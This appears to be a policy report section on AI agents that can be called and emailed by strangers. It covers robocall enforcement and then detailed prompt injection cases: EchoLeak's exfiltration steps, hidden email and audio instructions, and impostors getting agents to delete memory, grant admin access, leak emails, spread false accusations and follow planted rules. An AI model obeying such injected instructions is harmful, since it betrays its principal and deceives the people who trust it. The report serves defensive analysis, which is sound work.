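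### Private suits at $500 to $1,500 a call

A person who receives an illegal artificial-voice call can sue for $500 without proving any loss, and a court can triple this if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. People on the Do Not Call list can claim up to the same amounts after more than one illegal sales call from the same company within a year. Lawyers often combine thousands of claims in a class action, since few would take a single case worth $500.

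The Chicago restaurant that received eleven calls about a booking it didn't have could claim $5,500 if it takes reservations on a mobile phone and never consented to the calls. A court could triple that to $16,500. If the calls went to an ordinary business landline, the restaurant has no such claim, even though they disrupted its evening just as much.

If a platform places 100,000 calls a day and 1% of them reach mobiles whose owners haven't consented, one day's calls could cost it $500,000 in damages. That gives Google or Meta a strong reason to check numbers before calling. Private suits put the most pressure on legitimate callers, because a fraudster with no assets in the United States can ignore them.

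Email recipients have almost no equivalent right to sue. CAN-SPAM lets internet access providers and public authorities sue, but not the person who received the message. Jeff Sebo could not have used it to sue over the forty emails from iLands agents.

| Tool | Main advantage | Main problem with agents' calls |
|---|---|---|
| FCC fine | Can be large enough to worry a solvent company | Binds only after a court judgment, possibly years later |
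| Removal from the database | Works within days of the order, without a court | Also cuts off a platform's honest users |
| Private suit | The recipient needs no regulator's help and no proof of loss | Misses most calls to business landlines |
| State attorney general | Can act for many people who would never sue | Unlikely to take up one restaurant's complaint |

A fixed penalty each time a platform ignores a complaint about an agent would fill part of the gap. A small-claims court could handle the case, and the restaurant would not have to show whether the user or the software chose to make the call.

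### Calls, complaints and losses since 2021

If enforcement works, Americans should receive fewer unwanted calls and lose less money. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates the number of robocalls, and the Federal Trade Commission counts complaints and reported losses.

| Approximate figures | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robocalls, legal and illegal | 50 billion | 53 billion |
| Complaints about unwanted calls | 5 million | 2 million |
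| Reported losses to fraud that began with a phone call | $690 million | $950 million |
| Reported losses to all fraud | $5.8 billion | $12.5 billion |

Complaints fell by more than half while the number of robocalls hardly changed. Phone companies may be blocking or labelling more of the worst calls, or people may have stopped bothering to complain. YouMail's robocall count includes pharmacy reminders and other calls that people want, so it could stay level even if scam calls became rarer.

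Losses to phone fraud rose by more than a third, partly because of inflation. Total fraud losses rose much faster, but many of those cases began online and never involved a phone call, so the total is of little use for judging telephone rules. Both figures exclude unreported fraud.

Regulatory Oversight cites two more recent estimates, one that Americans lost $789 million to robocall fraud in 2024, and another from the National Association of Attorneys General that they lost nearly $2 billion to scam robocalls and texts in 2025. Because the second estimate includes texts, the two don't show how much robocall losses changed.

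None of these series can isolate the effect of one measure, because call signing, the database, faster tracing and better blocking software all spread in the same few years, while scammers moved to texts and social media. The mass removals of August 2025 came too late to affect the 2024 figures. The car-warranty case is more informative because one type of call collapsed soon after one order.

The number of calls will become a poorer measure of harm as agents spread. At a 2026 conference of attorneys general, industry representatives asked regulators to focus less on call volume and more on fraudulent calls, according to Kelley Drye's *2026 NAAG Robocall Summit* (2026). The argument is sound for agents, although companies that make many calls have an obvious interest in it. Forty tailored scam calls would barely change a total of 53 billion, while a million welcome restaurant bookings would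 make the problem look worse.

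## Protecting agents from attacks by callers and senders

Any stranger can call or email an AI agent that has a public phone number and email address. The agent's language model receives the principal's instructions and the stranger's message as one text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an attacker puts instructions in the message, the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

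*AutoPI* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents, notes that prompt injection has ranked first on a widely used list of security risks for language-model software since the list began in 2023. More and more specialists think developers can contain the problem but will probably never eliminate it.

*Agentic Email* explains the danger using the "lethal trifecta", the software developer Simon Willison's term for the combination of content from untrusted sources, access to sensitive information, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An agent with a public address usually needs untrusted content and outside communication to do its job, so access to sensitive information is the easiest to limit. In this respect, an agent with its own, nearly empty mailbox is much safer than one that reads its principal's mailbox.

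### Instructions hidden in an email

An attacker can word the instruction like ordinary business prose or hide it from human readers. Common ways to hide it are white text on a white background, letters one pixel high, and special characters that software reads but screens don't display.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

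1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the mailbox, finds the email and follows the instructions in it.
3. Copilot adds an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format.
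4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. A rule against loading images from unknown sites should have prevented this, but the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

The employee clicked nothing and saw at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security reported it, and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database rated it at 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that worked only if the victim clicked a link.

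A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack used a hidden instruction in an email to make the tool collect private data and visit the attacker's website. Because the visit came from ChatGPT's servers, the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in company records.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5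 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know. The models tested are also out of date. Even so, a 0.5% success rate is worrying for an inbox that anyone can email. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sent 200 different emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

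Repeatedly approaching an agent takes far less effort than some attackers already spend on deceiving people. In *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, Neely (2026) recalls a record theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which attackers posed as recruiters and interviewed one engineer for months to get malicious software onto a work computer.

Criminals seem to have started targeting agents only recently. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote that almost all the prompt injection they saw in real emails was meant to fool AI security filters (*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*). By October, the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

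Counts of hidden characters are a poor measure of this trend. Microsoft's detections jumped from about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 to over 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). But the senders were mostly trying to evade ordinary spam filters. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that invisible characters can break up words before a filter reads them. A filter that looks for "funding" then misses the word, while a person sees nothing odd.

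### Instructions by text and phone

Text messages carry the same risk. A text may be too short for elaborate instructions, but it can direct the agent to a web page that contains the rest. A caller can say the instructions aloud. Many voice agents transcribe the caller's speech first, so the words reach the model as text.

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents as card-service representatives for a bank. Simulated callers took each agent through 100 scenarios three times, making 3,300 calls in total. An agent passed only if it both said the right things and took the right actions in the bank's database.

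The agents passed 32 of 33 calls with a spoken prompt injection, and the remaining call produced no verdict. They were much worse at withholding information. When a caller tried to find out which answer had failed the identity check, they passed 13 of 33 calls, and when a caller tried to get a name or address, they passed 11. If an agent refuses to cancel a card but reveals that only the address was wrong, the caller knows what to correct before calling again.

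The agents also gave in to pressure. The bank's procedure was to freeze a lost card before replacing it, but when a caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents followed the procedure on one call out of 33. The good result on prompt injection comes from a single scenario, so it is weak evidence about how the agents would handle a determined attacker.

Some newer models process sound directly, so attackers can hide instructions in audio. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings so that the model detected an instruction while people heard only a slight echo. Average success rates on 13 models ranged from 79% to 96%. The attack also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure download malicious files and email out users' information.

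The attacker needs access to the inner workings of the model or a closely related one, which are public for many models. The researchers considered uploaded recordings, online videos and meetings, not phone calls, and the heavy compression on phone networks might destroy such subtle changes to the audio. An agent that opens emailed audio attachments is probably more exposed than one that only answers the phone.

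### Pretending to be the principal

An attacker who can pass for the principal doesn't need to hide anything. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests of this. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had their own mailboxes, long-term memory and Discord accounts. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how common they were, and the agents ran on software in early development.

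One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the permanent user ID and refused to cooperate in the channel where they had already been talking, but it accepted the name in a new private channel. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access.

An attacker can impersonate an agent's principal by spoofing caller ID or cloning a voice on a phone call, or by putting the principal's name in an email's display name. An agent that obeys any call that appears to come from the principal's number gives control to anyone who can spoof that number.

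Some researchers obtained private information without impersonating anyone. One claimed to have an urgent deadline, and an agent handed over a list of 124 emails with senders and subject lines, then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it provided the text without removing the number.

### Login codes and inherited numbers

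An attacker who knows an agent's number or email address can have a website send the agent a login code, then write to the agent posing as the website's support team and ask for the code. Any account the agent opened with that number or address is at risk.

A safer design never shows the agent any codes, so the agent can't reveal them. The channel provider could hold back every code unless the agent had started a login in the past few minutes. If the agent had, software could enter the code, but only on the website that sent it.

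Phone numbers also pass from one customer to the next. US phone companies must leave a number unused for at least 45 days before they reassign it, but people and companies may keep texting the former holder for years. An agent given the number could receive that person's login codes and medical reminders, or answer yes to a pharmacy's question about a refill because it mistakes the question for part of its job.

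When a platform gives up a number, the next holder may also receive verification codes for every account that the old agent opened with it. The FCC runs a database that shows callers whether a number has been disconnected since a given date, but it helps only if they check it. Platforms should therefore remove a number from an agent's accounts before returning it, and channel providers that expect agents to come and go quickly should wait much longer than 45 days before reassigning numbers. Email addresses cost almost nothing to create, so mailbox providers have little reason to reuse them.

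### Costly calls and endless conversations

Some phone numbers, often abroad, charge callers a high price per minute and pay part of it to whoever holds the number. A fraudster can leave an agent a missed call from one, or list it in an email as the number for questions about an order. If the agent calls, the fraudster earns money for as long as it stays on the line. Agents are good targets for this scam because they can wait on hold for hours.

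An attacker can also waste an agent's money without making any. In the Discord study, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. This used only about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), which cost little. In another test, ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each disabled an agent's mail server.

Voice conversations cost more. Based on estimates by Meyer and colleagues, they cost roughly 70 cents to $7 an hour, before phone charges. At $7 an hour, an attacker who kept a hundred calls going at once for a day would cost the agent's operator more than $16,000.

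### Turning the agent against people who trust it

A hijacked agent can deceive people who would ignore a stranger. After the two weeks of tests, one of the researchers again posed as an agent's owner and accused an invented man of planning violence. Within minutes, the agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list. A fraudster could similarly use a supplier's agent to tell customers that the company's bank details had changed. The emails would come from its real address and pass every authentication check.

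An attack can continue to cause damage after the conversation ends. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added rules disguised as holidays. The agent followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the document with another agent. Blocking the researcher's messages would have done little while the link stayed in memory.

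Cruder attacks failed. The agents refused commands hidden in encoded text or in images, and one rejected more than 14 attempts to gain privileges with fake administrator commands. An agent also refused to forge a sender's address, however harmless the researcher made it sound. Most of the successful attacks looked like ordinary requests, which makes them the hardest for a filter to recognise.

### Why a valid signature does not make a message safe

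DMARC and call signing check whether a sender or caller has the right to use a domain or number, but they don't check the content, so an email or call that passes can still contain hostile instructions. An honest sender can also relay such instructions without noticing, for example by forwarding a customer's email.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes a similar point about Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digital signatures to protect purchases by agents. The signatures protect the transaction but not the reasoning that led to it, so an agent manipulated into choosing the wrong purchase can still make a properly signed payment that the user never wanted.

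Authentication still helps decide whose messages can count as instructions. A platform could require a DMARC pass and the principal's exact address before its agent treats an email as an instruction, and have the agent treat everything else as information. For risky actions, even the principal's authenticated address shouldn't be enough, because someone may have broken into the principal's mailbox.

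### Defences and their limits

An **allowlist** restricts an agent to approved correspondents. It suits an agent that orders from five regular suppliers but would make a recruiting agent useless, since that agent has to hear from strangers. It also doesn't protect an agent if an attacker breaks into an approved supplier's mailbox. A looser version would let strangers' messages through but allow the agent only to reply, not to make payments, forward anything or open accounts.

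**Confirming the principal by a second channel** works only if the attacker doesn't control that channel. A researcher tested this by emailing two of the Discord agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents didn't believe the email, but they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the researcher had said was stolen. They reached the right answer, but a thief using that account would have given them the same assurance. A prompt in the platform's own app, on a device that the principal registered earlier, would be stronger evidence. The platform would also need a way to help principals who had really lost access, because these two agents would have turned them away.

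**Separating reading from acting** limits what a successful prompt injection can do. Agentic CPA's *sandboxing the inbox* describes a version for accountants. An AI without tools reads the invoice and extracts the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date. A second agent, which can make payments, receives only those fields. The fields leave little room for an instruction, but they can contain false information, so the second agent still has to check them against the company's records.

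**Narrow permissions** are among the protections with the clearest test results. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested seven models as voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. An automated attacker held 250 conversations with each model. The study compared agents that could read customers' full records with agents that could only send limited queries to a database.

| Attacker's aim | Success with full records, lowest and highest model | Success with limited queries |
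|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 14–28% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Plant false instructions | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Waste the agent's time and resources | 37–72% | 45–71% |

Limited access stopped the attacks that depended on reading records but hardly affected those that wasted the agent's time. For five of the seven models, planting false instructions became slightly easier. The models are old and another AI judged the results, so the contrast between the columns matters more than the exact percentages. With full access, human attackers got past the identity check more often than automated ones, so the zeros may not hold against a skilled person.

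**Human approval** of risky actions can stop a payment, but it wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because nobody would think to require approval for loading an image. People also tend to click "yes" if a system asks too often. And a hijacked agent may describe its own action misleadingly, as the contest required, so ordinary software rather than the agent should fill in the approval screen with the actual recipient, account number and amount. *Agentic Email* describes a stricter arrangement: the agent can only read mail and save draft replies as plain text for a person to review. This prevents the agent from contacting outsiders, but also makes it much less useful.

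**Spending caps** limit financial losses even when the agent doesn't notice an attack, but they don't protect information. A limit of $5 and 30 minutes per call, with premium-rate numbers blocked, would make most scams that run up call charges unprofitable. It would also cut off some genuine calls to insurers with long queues, so the principal should be able to extend a call in progress.

**Inbound screening** checks messages before the agent reads them. MachineMail, a mailbox service for agents that launched in November 2026, scores each incoming message for hostile intent, according to Neely. But a screener that uses a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text that instructed AI scanners to classify it as harmless.

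Developers' own figures for such defences deserve some scepticism. *AutoPI* cites a test of twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of their developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but once attackers adapted to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In another test, attackers with full knowledge of the systems beat each of eight agent defences more than half the time. Screening is still useful because it stops unsophisticated attacks with little effort, but a platform shouldn't let an agent make payments just because an email has passed a filter.

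### One invoice and two agents

On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime observed an invoice fraud that hid instructions for AI agents in its emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which went mainly to companies' financial controllers. They contained invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, along with an invented earlier conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire. The display names matched the target company's founders or chief executives. The hidden text was tiny and white, and used characters that don't appear on a screen.

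The campaign is evidence that criminals are trying this, but it doesn't show that any agent has paid. Suppose Hartley, the printing company, receives a similar invoice for $8,800.

In the poorly protected version, a single agent reads Hartley's mail, keeps its accounts and can pay any bill. The attacker owns the sending domain, so the email passes DMARC. The agent reads the invoice, the fake approval from Hartley's director, and a hidden instruction to pay at once and leave the payment out of the daily summary. It takes the discount and sends $7,920. The director's summary that evening looks normal. An accountant finds the payment three weeks later, and by then the attacker has probably moved the money.

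In the well-protected version, the mailbox provider removes invisible characters and warns that the display name matches the director's but the address doesn't. Even if both safeguards fail, the email goes to an AI with no tools, which extracts the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account. The hidden instruction may fool this AI, but the AI can only fill in the fields wrongly.

Ordinary software compares the fields with Hartley's records. It finds no such supplier and no matching order, so it holds the payment and asks the director to approve it in an app. The director doesn't recognize the company or the account and rejects the payment. The platform saves the email and searches for copies in other customers' mailboxes.

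If the thief had instead broken into a real supplier's mailbox and changed only the bank account, the supplier's name would match but the account number wouldn't. Someone at Hartley could then phone the supplier on the number already on file. These precautions can cost money, though. If the invoice had been genuine and the director had taken two days to approve it, Hartley would have lost an $880 discount.

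### Duties for platforms and channel providers

A rule that penalises platforms for skipping precautions against hijacking has to say what the precautions are.

| Minimum defence | Who provides it | Main cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or account tools for the AI that reads strangers' messages | Platform | The agent handles unusual requests less flexibly |
| Approval in an app for new payees, shared files and messages to many contacts | Platform | Delays, and some approvals without reading |
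| Caps on spending and call length, with premium-rate numbers blocked | Platform and channel provider | Some long genuine calls end early |
| Login codes kept out of the agent's conversations | Channel provider | Some unusual login pages stop working |
| Authentication results passed on to the platform with each call or email | Channel provider | Almost none |
| Regular tests by attackers who adapt to the defences | Platform | Expense, which weighs most on start-ups |

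The defences should depend on what an agent can do. An agent that only books restaurant tables and has access only to a first name and a time needs little more than a cap on calls. One that can pay bills or read a medical inbox needs nearly all the defences in the table. Small platforms could also keep their costs down by offering agents with fewer powers.

When someone hijacks an agent, the platform should warn the principal and everyone the agent contacted while under the attacker's control. US states already require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data, but a hijacked agent could send customers a fake notice of new bank details without leaking any data. Those customers need a warning most urgently, since they may be about to pay. A short message within a day would be more useful to them than a full explanation after a month. The platform should send it through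 a channel other than the agent's address, which the customers no longer have reason to trust.

Incident reports would help platforms learn from each other's failures. Li and colleagues suggest detailed logs of what voice agents do, reports of privacy violations and unauthorised actions, and live monitoring that passes risky calls to a person. A duty to report every attempted prompt injection would overwhelm the authority with reports of spam. It would make more sense to require reports only when an agent leaked data, spent money or contacted people on an attacker's instructions, or when a flaw could expose many users.

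The handling of EchoLeak is a reasonable model for when to publish reports on flaws. Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw privately and published the details in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Earlier publication would have shown attackers how to exploit it. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid that risk and put some pressure on a company that was slow to fix a flaw.

Suspension has to be quicker than either kind of report. The channel provider can block the agent's outgoing calls and messages within minutes while keeping the incoming ones as evidence. The platform should search the agent's memory for planted instructions before restarting the agent, or the attack may resume.

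Fast suspension can also be abused. A competitor could send a company's agent hostile emails or file false complaints to get it switched off on a busy day. The provider should look for signs that the agent has misbehaved, suspend only the affected functions, and have a person review the case within hours.
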